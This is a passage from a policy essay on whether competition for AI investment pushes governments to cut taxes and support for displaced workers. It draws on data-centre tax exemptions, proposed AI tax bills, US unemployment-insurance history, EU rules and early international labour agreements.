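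The US cited forced labour to justify its July tariffs of 10% to 12.5% on goods from 60 economies (*US to impose new tariffs under Section 301 investigations*, 2026). In November, the US Trade Representative made further findings against 14 economies over excess manufacturing capacity (*USTR Makes Determinations and Proposes Actions in 14 Section 301 Investigations*, 2026). Neither action was about digital taxes, but the US could use the same law to impose tariffs in response to them. A change of president might not end the dispute, since TaxProf Blog's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariffs in Response to European DSTs* (2026) notes that talk of retaliation is neither new nor especially partisan.

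This pressure differs from tax competition because the tax base would not move. Google's users in France would not leave the country because of a digital services tax. If France dropped the tax, it would be because a more powerful government had threatened its exporters. Aslak Berg of the Centre for European Reform, a think tank, makes this point in *Trump targets EU digital taxes with 100% tariff threat* (2026), and argues that the threat makes access to the American market depend on obeying American preferences, a precedent that the EU "cannot accept".

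If governments all fear losing business to each other, they can agree on a minimum tax so that none of them has to worry about being undercut. That agreement does not stop the United States from punishing them all, unless it joins or they are strong enough together to retaliate. A country that would collect €300 million from a digital services tax but sells €20 billion of goods a year to the United States has little reason to risk punishment alone. The EU can resist more easily because American companies also need access to its market.

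## What governments have offered AI companies and displaced workers

Premise 5 also has a political side. If AI puts governments under more pressure than trade did, we would expect them to give AI companies generous concessions and promise little to people who lose work. American states did give generous concessions, but by 2026 many were trying to withdraw them. Members of Congress proposed a lot of support for displaced workers but enacted none of it.

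### Tax exemptions for data centres

Forty American states subsidise data centres, according to *States Began Scaling Back Expensive Subsidies for Data Centers* (2026) from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a left-leaning research group. The most common subsidy is a sales tax exemption for servers and other equipment. Owners replace servers every few years, so the exemption keeps saving them money long after the building is finished.

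Tax breaks for data centres have cost states far more than legislators expected. Virginia, which has more data centres than any other state, first expected to give up about $2.1 million a year. By the 2025 budget year it was giving up $1.9 billion, according to The Commonwealth Institute's *Virginia’s Data Center Tax Debate* (2026), and five companies received 82% of the benefit in 2023. In Texas, the cost rose from $150 million in 2024 to more than $1 billion a year. Cobler and Mahajan (2026), in *Texas losing a billion dollars a year on data center tax break*, expect the state's exemption to become the most expensive in the country. Louisiana is giving Meta an estimated $3.3 billion in tax breaks for a single $10 billion data centre, according to Fortune (2026). At least 14 states do not publish what their subsidies cost.

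Whether a sales tax exemption is a favour is debatable. The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes, argues that a server is production equipment like a machine tool, and that 46 states either exempt manufacturing machinery automatically or have no sales tax. This is a fair point about tax design, but the state still has to do without the revenue or raise it from someone else.

### Would the data centres have come anyway?

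Andy Cvengros, who helps run the data-centre business of the property company JLL, told Fortune (2025) that a state without the exemptions is "often a nonstarter" for the largest cloud companies.

The best evidence comes from Georgia, where researchers at the University of Georgia's Carl Vinson Institute of Government estimated that 70% of data-centre construction would have happened without the exemption. Their estimate came from a statistical model that used data on data centres in all 50 states. The state gave up $474.2 million in the 2025 budget year, according to the Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (2025), which summarises the study.

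That figure exaggerates the loss, because Georgia could not have taxed equipment in data centres that would have gone elsewhere. Excluding that 30%, the loss is about $332 million. The extra construction and operations brought the state $41.5 million in tax, so the exemption left it roughly $290 million worse off. Assuming the extra tax grew in proportion to the number of data centres attracted, the exemption would need to have attracted about 77% of the data centres for the state to break even.

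Counties have more to gain from data centers than the state does, and a county can benefit from one even when the state loses money. A typical three-building data center complex near Atlanta, worth more than $2 billion, would owe $33.6 million in property tax, of which local governments waive $5.9 million and collect the rest. But children elsewhere in Georgia may lose school funding. *Georgia's building boom for data centers comes with a cost for schools* (Jacobson, 2026) reports a watchdog group's estimate that tax breaks could cost the state's schools hundreds of millions of dollars.

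Virginia's exemption looks better when measured by labour income. A state study credited it with about $6 of labour income for every $1 of tax given up, which made it the state's second-best incentive, according to Cardinal News (2026). But that income goes to workers, and at the 5.4% that the average Virginian pays in state income tax, $6 of wages returns only about 32 cents to the treasury. Cardinal News points out that the only sure way to test the exemption's effect would be to abolish it and see which companies leave.

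### States start to pull back

Georgia's legislature voted in 2024 to suspend the exemption for the largest projects. Governor Brian Kemp vetoed the bill, saying the change would be abrupt and could undermine investment. The exemption is due to expire at the end of 2031, and AJC's *DATA SURGE* (2026) reports that it will cost more than $700 million a year from 2027.

By 2026, at least 25 states had bills to repeal or restrict data-centre subsidies, according to CBPP. Eight states passed one, but only Maine repealed its subsidies entirely. The governors of Illinois, Massachusetts and Ohio paused their programmes. Arizona's budget suspended its tax exemption through 2029 (Priest, 2026, *Data centers dominated 2026 session*). Washington State's governor wants to end the state's last exemption for new data centres. If the legislature agrees, this would raise more than $25 million a year (Robinson,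 2026, *Data Centers To Lose Out on Tax Breaks*).

The biggest fight was in Virginia, where the Senate voted to end the tax exemption for data centres in 2027. This would have raised more than $1.9 billion for state and local governments over the two-year budget. The senators wanted to spend the money on public employees' pay and on making health care and childcare more affordable. The House wanted to keep the exemption, and the dispute held up the budget for months. The state eventually kept the exemption but imposed a temporary tax of 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour on data centres' electricity. It will return anything it collects above $600 million a year.

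States that feared losing data centres to each other still tried to tax them more, mostly because the subsidies had become so expensive and the data centres so unpopular. A simple race to the bottom doesn't predict this. The states compete mainly with one another, and the United States as a whole loses nothing if a data centre moves from Georgia to Alabama. These cases therefore show how competition for AI investment works, but not how strong it is between countries.

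### Incentives from other national governments

India has made the most open bid for foreign AI business. In its February 2026 budget, it offered foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047 on services they sell to customers abroad from Indian data centres. Sales to Indian customers must go through an Indian reseller, which pays tax as normal. The offer costs India little at first, because it mostly covers business that India did not have.

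In November 2025 the British government announced electricity discounts of up to £24 per megawatt-hour, from 2027, for data centres in "AI growth zones" where the grid has spare power. A 100-megawatt data centre that ran constantly would save up to £21 million a year. In 2025 South Korea added AI to the list of strategic technologies that qualify for its largest tax credits.

Some Chinese provinces have cut electricity bills by up to half for data centres that use Chinese chips. The aim is to build a domestic industry that the United States cannot cut off, so the discounts have more to do with strategic rivalry than with tax competition.

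### Did social programmes pay for the concessions?

No government published a decision to cut a social programme to pay for any of these state or national incentives. Virginia comes closest, because legislators there had to choose between an exemption for data centres and more money for health care and childcare. Non-workers there missed an increase rather than losing existing support.

The strongest candidate for a real cut in support is the American tax and spending law of July 2025, H.R. 1. It permanently allowed companies to deduct the full cost of new equipment in the year they buy it, which is valuable to those equipping data centres. It also cut federal health programmes, mainly Medicaid, by about $1 trillion over ten years, and food aid by nearly $190 billion. The Commonwealth Institute says the cuts partly paid for the tax breaks.

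That is arithmetically true of every tax cut in the law. But the equipment deduction applies to tractors as well as servers, and it cost about $360 billion out of roughly $4.5 trillion in tax cuts. Most of those cuts extended lower income taxes for households. The law also added more than $3 trillion to deficits, so Congress borrowed much of the money. The law's supporters defended the Medicaid cuts as a way to reduce waste and get people into work. A Congress with no interest in AI could easily have passed the same law.

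The law still matters for people displaced by AI. From 2027, many adults without disabilities or young children will have to show 80 hours a month of work, training or volunteering to keep Medicaid. Someone whose occupation has disappeared will find it harder to meet this requirement than someone between jobs.

Ministers justified Britain's reduction in disability payments for new claimants by citing the rising number of claims and their wish to get more people into work. When governments do cut spending because of rivalry with another country, they sometimes say so. In February 2025, Britain announced that it would cut foreign aid, which supports poor people abroad, from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income to pay for defence against Russia.

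### American bills for people displaced by AI

Members of Congress have proposed several ways to tax AI and spend the money on workers. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the most detailed bill on 6 August 2026 (U.S. House of Representatives, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, 2026). Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, followed in September with a bill for an "AI Horizon Fund" (Roll Call, *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'*, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders had already proposed a national fund that would own half of the leading AI companies. Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii was drafting two bills in March (Kumaresan, *AI Tax Coming?*, 2026).

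| Proposal | Tax | Trigger | What people would get | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casar | 2% of the value of tokens or 3% of AI revenue, whichever is more | Rates rise when unemployment is above 5% | Publicly funded jobs and some training | With two House committees |
| Kelly | Taxes on digital advertising, AI use and AI companies' excess profits | None reported | Unemployment benefits of at least 75% of former pay for 26 weeks; paid service programmes | Introduced; no co-sponsors in September |
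| Sanders | One-off 50% tax, paid in shares | None | Dividends; money for health, education and housing | Introduced; no co-sponsors in September |
| Schatz | Progressive tax on AI revenue | Unemployment above 5.5% for two quarters in a row | Public jobs for people whose jobs have gone | Drafts |

None has passed either chamber, and any bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will expire.

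Casar's bill addresses some weaknesses of a token tax. A company pays the higher of two amounts, one based on its AI revenue and the other on the value of its tokens. The token amount applies only if the tokens are worth more than one and a half times the revenue, which could happen at a search company that gives its AI away free. A business that replaces staff with a free model it runs itself also pays the tax. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) gives the rates, which start low, and surveys rival bills. At the starting rate, every $10 billion of AI sales would raise $300 million, enough for 5,000 jobs that cost $60,000 a year each. If AI displaced 2% of the American workforce, roughly three million such jobs would be needed, and funding them at that rate would require $6 trillion of AI sales. Most of the money would therefore have to come from the bill's higher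 rates.

The bills with Republican sponsors are much cheaper. One would improve tracking of layoffs caused by AI and study retraining. Another would give companies a tax credit of up to $2,500 a year for each employee they train to use AI, but neither bill would pay people who don't have jobs.

The economist Robert Litan takes a different approach in *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, published by the Brookings Institution. In 2001, he and Lori Kletzer proposed wage insurance, similar to the pay top-ups for older workers that Congress later added to Trade Adjustment Assistance. The new plan is a think tank proposal and not yet a bill.

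### People who were never hired

Much of the harm attributed to AI so far is reduced hiring, which most of these proposals address poorly. Kelly's 75% is a share of former pay, so a graduate who has never had a job would receive nothing from it and would have to rely on his paid service programmes. Wage insurance of the 2001 kind would also exclude that graduate, because it is based on the difference between a worker's old and new wages.

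Casar's public jobs don't depend on past earnings in the same way, so someone looking for a first job could in principle get one. His bill would provide no income to people who can't work, although it would also pay for child care and elder care. Sanders's dividend is the only one of these ideas that could send people cash whether or not they had ever worked. But Roll Call says it would go to "taxpayers", and a narrow definition of that word could exclude the people who need the money most.

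The triggers can also miss people who stop looking for work. Suppose the labour force is 170 million and 4.1% of it, about 7 million people, are unemployed. AI then eliminates 3 million jobs. If everyone who loses a job keeps looking for work, unemployment rises to 5.9% and triggers Schatz's response. If half of them stop looking, the official rate reaches only 5.0% and does not trigger it, although just as many people have lost their jobs.

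Casar's bill uses a broader measure called U-4, according to PolicyRisk, a service that summarises legislation. U-4 adds people who want a job and looked for one in the past year but stopped because they think there is none for them. If all 1.5 million who gave up met that definition, U-4 would still be 5.9%. But it leaves out anyone who has not looked for over a year, or who stopped because of illness or to care for a relative.

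Even people who qualify for unemployment insurance often don't receive it. Only 26% of unemployed Americans applied for it in 2022, according to Chao (2026) in *Ideas for Shared Economic Prosperity in the AI Transition*. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* attributes this to confusing rules, the spread of gig work and a complicated application. A higher benefit would not help people who never claim it, and Chao also suggests a cash income floor for displaced workers.

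### Europe, Britain, South Korea and China

The European Union has a fund for displaced workers, and since 2021 its rules have explicitly covered automation. The fund is usually available once 200 workers are made redundant at one company or in one region. It pays for training, job search and help in starting a business, while national governments remain responsible for unemployment benefits. Between 2014 and 2020, regions with high youth unemployment could also use it for people under 25 who had neither work nor training. The current rules dropped this provision, so people who were never hired no longer qualify.

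In February 2024, EU leaders cut €1.3 billion from this fund's allowance for the rest of the seven-year budget. The money helped pay for a package that was mostly aid to Ukraine but included €1.5 billion for defence technology. This is the closest example to the trade-off that pessimists predict, since a programme for displaced workers shrank while spending on strategic rivalry grew. But governments had left much of the allowance unused for years, and none of the money went to AI companies.

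Britain offers more support to people without a work history. Its jobs guarantee provides a six-month paid job to people aged 18 to 21 who have claimed Universal Credit and looked for work for 18 months. They qualify whether or not they have worked before, and regardless of why they can't find a job. The November 2025 budget set aside £820 million over three years for this and other help for young people. Those who have stopped looking for work, or who live with their parents and have never claimed Universal Credit, do not qualify.

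Since 2021, South Korea has also paid poorer jobseekers who don't qualify for unemployment insurance, including young people who have never worked. The benefit was initially 500,000 won (about $350) a month for six months, and recipients have to follow a job-search plan. The country's AI law, which took effect in January 2026, mainly promotes the industry and manages its risks, and it created no benefit for displaced workers.

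China has put more of the burden on employers. In a case that Beijing's labour authorities publicised in December 2025, arbitrators ruled that a company could not lawfully dismiss a worker simply because AI had taken over his job. The ruling protects people who already have jobs, but those looking for a first job can't claim unemployment insurance, which requires a year of contributions. The government pays companies up to 1,500 yuan (about $210) for each new graduate or registered unemployed young person they hire, but this doesn't help those who remain unemployed.

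Most of these programmes for young people predate current worries about AI or have other stated aims. They would still help some of the people AI affects, much as disability insurance helped Americans hurt by Chinese imports.

### The competitiveness argument in politics

Opponents of taxing AI often say that taxes would send investment elsewhere. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, whose members include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, told Spotlight PA (2026) that ending Pennsylvania's tax exemption would turn investors away because most other states offer one. He told E&E News that even revising an exemption creates uncertainty for companies that plan years ahead. West Virginia's governor, Patrick Morrisey, made the same argument when promoting a law that frees data centres from local zoning and electricity rules.

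National governments compete with other countries. In August, Senator Ron Wyden proposed to stop data centres from deducting the full cost of equipment at once and to charge their operators a new tax, with displaced workers as a priority for the money. Analysts at the Tax Foundation replied that this could drive data centres overseas, and that taxing profits would do less harm to American competitiveness. Leddy describes both positions in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*.

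Deducting the cost of equipment immediately, rather than over several years, saves companies a modest amount. Suppose a company buys $10 billion of equipment and pays 21% tax on its profits. Deducting the full cost at once saves $2.1 billion in tax immediately. Spreading the deduction evenly over five years saves the same total, but at 5% interest the delay makes it worth about $190 million less, or 1.9% of the cost of the equipment. A 6% sales tax on the equipment would cost the company about three times as much, so states have more influence over where data centres go than this part of the federal tax code does.

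Some people who take foreign competition seriously still oppose subsidies. Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute warns that if Americans block data centres, the jobs and tax base will go overseas. Yet he predicts that companies will build them in the United States without subsidies because demand is so strong, and he wants to abolish "all the subsidies". Kasia Tarczynska of Good Jobs First, which tracks public subsidies, agrees with him on subsidies from the other side of politics. Some in the industry would accept a tax on AI. Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, says it would willingly pay a 10% token tax. OpenAI and Anthropic did not answer Osmonbekov's questions about whether they support the proposed taxes, but the text of Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, from his office, quotes both companies' own suggestions for a public wealth fund.

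These arguments are all about taxes, subsidies and rules. None of the officials, legislators or companies named here opposed a benefit by arguing that paying it would help a rival country. In June 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, dismissed the idea of people living on government benefits instead of working, calling it a fantasy of the left. He objected to the way of life and didn't say that China would gain from it. Competition could still hold benefits down by blocking the taxes that would fund them, but so far there is no direct evidence that it has led a government to cut what people who do not work already receive.

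Public opinion gives legislators some room to resist. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) collects polls by campaign groups, which found that 64% of voters in closely contested states support new taxes on AI and large technology companies. Legislators also have something to bargain with, because a data centre needs land, power and usually a tax exemption. Virginia's Senate tried to trade the exemption for health care and childcare. Most of the more than 300 data-centre bills that CBPP counted in 41 states in 2026 had other aims, such as lower electricity bills, less water use and fewer secret deals.

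## How the United States and the European Union limited competition among their members

Premise 6 of the pessimistic argument is that governments cannot agree on a common floor for taxes, benefits or standards. A floor should be easiest to set inside a federation or a union, where a higher authority can make rules for every member. The United States did this for unemployment insurance in 1935, and every state had a scheme about two years later, though many were poor. The European Union has hardly tried to set benefit levels, but it restricts several ways its members could compete.

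### Why only Wisconsin went ahead

Massachusetts legislators considered an unemployment insurance bill as early as 1916. In Wisconsin, supporters introduced one in 1921 and reintroduced it in every legislature for the next ten years. Wisconsin passed its law in 1932, but at the end of 1934, after five years of depression, it was still the only state with one.

The main reason was competition, according to *Social Security In America*, an account by the Committee on Economic Security, which President Franklin Roosevelt appointed to plan social insurance. States feared that taxing their employers would help rivals in states without such a tax. *Unemployment Insurance, Then and Now, 1935-85* (Price, 1985) explains that they also worried that employers would leave or that new ones would stay away. Employers may eventually pass much of such a tax on to workers through lower wages, but a legislator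 in 1934 could hardly count on that.

Wisconsin softened the cost. Each employer paid into its own reserve account, and could pay less, or nothing, once the account was large enough.

### A tax that employers paid either way

Roosevelt's committee considered a single national scheme or federal grants to states that set up their own. It chose a tax credit instead, partly because its experts still disagreed about basic questions, such as whether employees should contribute, and wanted states to experiment. Many people also expected the Supreme Court to strike down a national scheme.

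Under the Social Security Act of 1935, employers of eight or more people paid a federal payroll tax, which reached 3% in 1938. An employer could use its payments into an approved state unemployment fund to offset up to 90% of this tax. The table shows the effect on an employer with a payroll of $100,000.

| Situation | Paid to the state | Paid to the federal government | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
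| Before the Act, state without a scheme | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Before the Act, state with a 2.7% contribution | $2,700 | $0 | $2,700 |
| 1938, state without a scheme | $0 | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| 1938, state with a 2.7% contribution | $2,700 | $300 | $3,000 |

Before the Act, this employer saved $2,700 a year if its state had no unemployment insurance. Under the Act, it saved nothing, because it had to pay that money to Washington instead, and the state's unemployed workers got no insurance. A state could now adopt insurance without relying on its neighbours to do the same, because the federal tax applied in those states either way.

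States joined quickly. Four passed laws in 1935 just before the Act, two just after it, 28 in 1936, and eight in the first months of 1937. With Wisconsin, that made 43 of the 48 states. Justice Benjamin Cardozo gave these figures in his majority opinion in *Steward Machine Co. v. Davis* (1937), in which the Supreme Court upheld the tax by five votes to four. By 1938 every state had a law.

The Steward Machine Company of Alabama sued for a refund of the $46.14 it had paid in tax, arguing, among other things, that Congress was coercing the states. Cardozo replied that temptation is not the same as coercion. Alabama had chosen to pass its law, could repeal it at any time, and had not complained. He also thought the Act gave states more freedom than before, because their wish to help the unemployed had been "paralyzed by fear" of losing business to their neighbours.

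That reasoning has limits. In 2012 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not threaten to take away all of a state's existing Medicaid money if it refused to extend the health programme to more poor adults. Expansion became optional, and ten states had still not joined in 2025, even though the federal government pays 90% of the cost. In 1938 a state could join without raising its employers' total tax bill. A state that expands Medicaid, by contrast, has to pay the other 10%, and some governors and legislators also oppose the programme itself.

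### What the states could still cut

The 1935 Act required states to have a scheme but set no minimum benefit. Its conditions mostly protected the money, which states had to deposit with the US Treasury and spend only on benefits. States also could not refuse someone benefits for turning down a job that was vacant because of a strike.

Most states started cautiously. They aimed to replace about half of a worker's wages, but all except two capped the benefit at $15 a week, and about four-fifths paid it for at most 16 weeks. They later became more generous without a federal order to do so. Price reports that by 1985 almost every state paid for up to 26 weeks. A simple race to the bottom would have made benefits less generous. But states also got stricter about whom they paid. In 1960, 15 states denied benefits for the rest of a person's unemployment if they refused suitable work, and by 1985,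 40 did.

The credit had a gap that let states compete on taxes again. To reward employers who rarely laid people off, Congress allowed states to charge them less and still gave them the full federal credit. If a state charged the employer in the table 1% instead of 2.7%, the employer paid $1,000 to the state and $300 to the federal government, so its total bill fell from $3,000 to $1,300. A state could therefore attract business by keeping its average rate low, as long as it formally based each employer's rate on layoffs.

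Inflation further weakened the federal unemployment tax. In 1939 Congress limited the tax to the first $3,000 of each worker's annual pay, to match the tax for old-age pensions. This made little difference at the time because most workers earned less than that. Congress raised the limit to $7,000 in 1983 and has not changed it since (EY 2026). To have kept up with prices since 1983, it would need to be roughly $23,000. Congress later tied the pension tax's limit to average wages, and in 2026 that limit is $184,500.

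The federal rate is now 6.0% and the credit 5.4%, according to Rottger (2025), in *2026 Unemployment Tax Outlook*. On the $7,000 of pay that is taxed, the tax is $420 and the credit $378. For a worker who earns $60,000, the credit is worth 0.6% of pay, compared with 2.7% in 1938. To match the 1938 share, it would have to be $1,620.

The credit is now so small that in some states employers would save money if the legislature abolished unemployment insurance. Washington State taxed the first $72,800 of each worker's pay in 2025, while Tennessee taxed only the federal minimum of $7,000, according to HRMorning, a trade publication. A Washington employer charged 1% on that full amount would pay $728, nearly twice the credit. No state has abolished its program, so something other than the credit must be keeping the more generous programs in place.

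### Competition over unemployment taxes

Researchers disagree about whether states set these taxes in response to their neighbours' taxes. *Essays on Interstate Competition in the Unemployment Insurance System* (Bassi, McMurrer and Vroman, 1998) contains two opposing analyses. In one, Laurie Bassi and Daniel McMurrer used data on the 48 mainland states from 1977 to 1990. When neighbouring states had lower taxes, a fall of one percentage point in their average rate was associated with a fall of 0.33 points in a state's own rate a year later, compared with 0.19 points when the neighbours had higher taxes.

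They concluded that states copy each other's tax cuts more readily than their tax increases. They estimated that intensifying competition had lowered the average tax from 1.43% of wages to 0.90% by 1993. They found no sign of lower or shorter benefits for those who qualified. But they thought states had saved money by letting fewer people qualify, since the share of unemployed people claiming benefits had fallen from almost 50% in the 1940s to under 30% in the 1980s.

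The difference between 0.33 and 0.19 is weaker evidence than it looks. Tax rates change slowly, so a state that had higher taxes than its neighbours last year usually has higher taxes this year too. The model omits the state's own previous rate, so it can fit this persistence only by giving a larger number to neighbours with low taxes, even if no state is responding to any other. Wayne Vroman, who wrote the second analysis, also found taxes lower than expected, but only after 1989 and by about 15% in 1994–96. He called for more research on what determines them.

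The evidence on companies is firmer. *The Effects of Unemployment Insurance Taxation on Multi-Establishment Firms* (Guo, 2020) compared factories in the same state and year whose owners had other plants in different states. The maximum unemployment insurance tax per worker ranged from under $400 a year in some states to over $2,000 in others. A typical difference in this maximum (one standard deviation) raised the chance that a company would close its higher-taxed plant by 0.2 percentage points, or 5% of the average closure rate. During the recession after the 2008 financial crisis, the effect was 10%. Legislators therefore have reason to worry about losing factories, but the risk is small in normal years.

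Low taxes can also lead to benefit cuts later, when unemployment funds run out of money. After 2009, ten states sharply reduced the number of weeks they paid benefits, which the Economic Policy Institute, a research group close to the unions, calls part of a race to the bottom. In an earlier paper, the institute reported that eight states had justified their cuts by citing insolvent unemployment funds. Both explanations can be true. Guo notes that 33 states had to borrow during the recession, and that only seven of them had been among the third of states with the highest maximum taxes. About four in ten of the high-tax states therefore ran out of money, compared with nearly four in five of the others.

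As of late 2026, 16 states pay unemployment benefits for fewer than 26 weeks, and Arkansas, Florida, Louisiana, North Carolina and Tennessee pay them for no more than 12, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *How Many Weeks of Unemployment Compensation Are Available?* Only 28% of unemployed Americans received benefits in 2025. Chiarenza reports in *Why don't more out-of-work people receive unemployment insurance?* that the share was 52% in Minnesota and 8% in Florida. Recipients get about 40% of their former earnings.

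This decline is fairly recent. The share of unemployed people with benefits tended to rise between 1979 and 1999, which is hard to explain if a race had been running since the 1940s. In the median state, the share was between 30% and 40% until 2009, then fell to 23% by 2024. *Understanding Eligibility and Take-Up in State Unemployment Insurance Programs* (Cramer and Nunn, 2026) attributes part of the fall to shorter time limits on benefits and part to longer unemployment, which leaves more people past the limit.

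### Cash assistance for poor families

Until 1996, the main American cash benefit for poor families was Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC), which mostly supported single mothers. Each state set its own benefit, and the federal government paid up to 80% of the cost. State politicians feared that a generous benefit would make their state a "welfare magnet", attracting poor people from elsewhere.

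Brueckner (2000) surveyed the research and found mixed evidence that poor families moved to get higher benefits. But governments may cut benefits because they believe families move for this reason, whether or not they do. In *Asymmetric Policy Interaction among Subnational Governments*, Figlio, Kolpin and Reid (1998) found that between 1983 and 1994 states responded at least twice as strongly when their neighbours cut benefits as when their neighbours raised them. Other researchers found only small responses to cuts between 1960 and 1990.

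In 1996 Congress replaced AFDC with Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF), which gave states much more freedom over the rules and a fixed sum of federal money. Suppose the federal government had been paying 60% of a state's spending on benefits. Under AFDC, the state paid $40 million of a $100 million increase and saved $40 million from a $100 million cut. Under TANF, it paid or saved the full $100 million.

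Congress expected states to face pressure to cut support, so it required each state to keep spending at least 80% of what it had spent in 1994, or 75% if it met targets for getting recipients into work. But neither this minimum nor the federal grant rises with prices, which have roughly doubled since then.

*Was There a 'Race to the Bottom' After Welfare Reform?* (Burns, 2012) compared competition between states before and after the reform. When neighbouring states cut the benefits that families actually received by 10%, a state cut its own by about 8.5% in 1983–91 and by 9.3% in 1997–2008. The increase is small, and both numbers are probably too high, because state policies change slowly and neighbours often resemble each other. After Burns controlled for each state's policy in the previous year, neighbours' official maximum benefits had little effect. States still seemed to follow each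 other on the benefits that families actually received, and on how quickly they withdrew benefits as a recipient earned more.

After the reform, states generally let recipients keep more of their earnings, but they also approved fewer applications and punished more people for breaking the rules. These changes favoured people who could find work over people who could not. The share of poor families with children who received cash assistance fell from about 68 in every 100 in 1996 to about 21 in 2020. Competition between states was at most one cause, since Congress and most states openly wanted fewer people on welfare.

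### Benefits that cross European borders

The European Union instead let its members keep control of their benefits, and since 1958 common rules have protected the claims of people who work in more than one country. A country must count years of insurance in other member states when it decides whether someone qualifies.

Germany, for example, pays an old-age pension only to people with at least five years of contributions. Without the EU rules, a woman who worked three years in Germany and 37 in Poland would lose what she had paid in Germany. Under the rules, Germany counts her Polish years towards the minimum. It can then work out the pension she would receive after 40 years in Germany, say €1,600 a month, and pay her three-fortieths of it, or €120. Poland pays for the other 37 years under its own rules.

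These rules stop governments from saving money at the expense of people who move, but they don't stop any government from cutting pensions for everyone. They also give much less protection to people who have not worked. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Germany could refuse basic assistance to a Romanian woman who had moved there and had neither worked nor looked for a job. The US Supreme Court has been stricter with states, and in 1999 it struck down a California rule that limited new residents to their previous state's benefit levels for their first year. American states therefore have more reason than EU countries to fear that generous benefits will attract people from elsewhere, and they can respond only by cutting benefits for everybody or making them harder to get.

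A common minimum benefit is unlikely, because EU measures on social security generally need the consent of all 27 governments. In 2023 the governments recommended that every member provide an adequate minimum income, but the recommendation is not binding.

### Limits on subsidies and cheap labour

The EU is stronger where it regulates competition directly. Its treaties forbid subsidies that favour particular companies and distort trade between members, unless the European Commission, the EU's executive, approves them. The Commission can order a government to recover the money. In 2016 it ordered Ireland to collect up to €13 billion from Apple because it found that two Irish tax rulings had given the company an unfair advantage. Ireland fought the order until 2024, when the Court of Justice upheld it. American states face no comparable rule when they compete for data centres by offering tax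 exemptions.

The ban covers only special favours. Ireland's standard corporate tax rate of 12.5% was legal because it was open to every trading company. Members can still compete with low rates if they accept losing revenue from companies that would have stayed anyway.

Other rules deal with posted workers, whom a company in one member state sends to do a job in another. Since 1996, employers have had to pay them at least the host country's minimum, and since 2020 the same pay that law or general collective agreements guarantee to local workers. But for up to two years the employer can keep paying social contributions at home. If a builder earns €3,000 a month and contributions are 27% in the host country and 20% at home, the employer saves €210 a month. The host country's pension and unemployment funds receive nothing for that job.

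The EU also pays its poorer members, which made it easier for them to accept open markets with richer ones. It set aside about €392 billion for these payments in 2021–27. Most of the money goes to infrastructure, training and business, and hardly any goes to benefits. The EU's fund for displaced workers started the same period with about €200 million a year, or roughly €15 for each unemployed person in the EU. EU leaders cut the fund in 2024.

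### After the 2004 enlargement

Ten countries joined the EU in May 2004. Eight of them had been communist, and an hour of work in Poland cost less than a fifth of what it cost in Germany. If competition inside a union shrinks welfare states, those of the older members should have shrunk after that.

Corporate tax rates fell. Slovakia and Poland both moved to 19% in 2004, neighbouring Austria cut its rate from 34% to 25% the next year, and Germany made a large cut in 2008. Social spending in the 15 older members together, by contrast, dipped and then rose. It was a little under 28% of GDP in 2003, roughly one percentage point lower in 2007, when economies were growing well and fewer people were unemployed, and about 30% in the recession of 2009.

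Those totals do not show individual cuts such as Germany's Hartz reforms, which took effect only eight months after the enlargement. But the German parliament had already passed them in 2003, when unemployment was about 10% and the budget was in deficit. Competition with eastern Europe may have contributed, since it was part of the German debate about labour costs, but the timing is weak evidence that it did.

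Britain and Ireland are more informative, because they admitted workers from the new members at once, while Germany and Austria kept restrictions until 2011. Both tightened the residence tests that newcomers had to pass, but neither cut benefits for everyone. Britain also required most workers from the eight ex-communist countries to complete a year of registered work before they could claim out-of-work benefits. Sweden also opened its labour market but added no such condition.

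Christian Dustmann, Tommaso Frattini and Caroline Halls (2010) found that newcomers who had lived in Britain for at least a year were about 60% less likely than natives to receive benefits or tax credits. Most were young and had come to work. Because they put little strain on the British budget, their arrival was a weak test of what a government would do if large numbers of people who needed support arrived.

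### Rules that lasted

The 1935 tax credit spread unemployment insurance quickly because states could no longer save their employers money by staying out. It failed to keep benefits adequate because Congress did not specify whom states had to cover or how much they had to pay, and because it fixed the taxable wage in dollars. Posted workers' pay, by contrast, follows wages in the host country, so it can rise without a new vote. A minimum benefit set as a percentage of former earnings could also rise with wages, though people who had never had a job would need a separate minimum.

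Even a well-designed rule limits competition only among members. In 2023, after the United States began to offer large subsidies for green industry, the European Commission relaxed its limits on members' subsidies and let governments match the subsidy a company could get outside Europe. It first used this provision in January 2024, when it approved €902 million of German support for a battery factory that the Swedish company Northvolt might otherwise have built in America. Northvolt went bankrupt in Sweden in 2025.

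## Agreements between independent countries on labour and taxes

Congress could tax employers in every American state, and the European Commission can order a government to recover a subsidy. Nobody has comparable power over independent countries, which can refuse to join an agreement or leave it later. Premise 6, that governments cannot agree on a common floor, is therefore most plausible here. But countries have agreed on several floors since 1906, and some have worked.

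### The ban on white phosphorus matches

In the nineteenth century, cheap matches were tipped with white phosphorus so that they would light on any rough surface. The fumes destroyed match workers' jawbones and killed some workers. By 1898 chemists had found a safer compound that also worked on any rough surface, but it cost more. If only one country banned white phosphorus, its match factories would be at a disadvantage at home and abroad.

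In September 1906, seven countries signed a convention in Berne that required members to ban the manufacture, import and sale of white phosphorus matches. Their factories no longer had to compete with cheaper white phosphorus matches in any member country. Manufacturers outside the convention could no longer sell these matches in member countries, and they lost another market each time a country joined.

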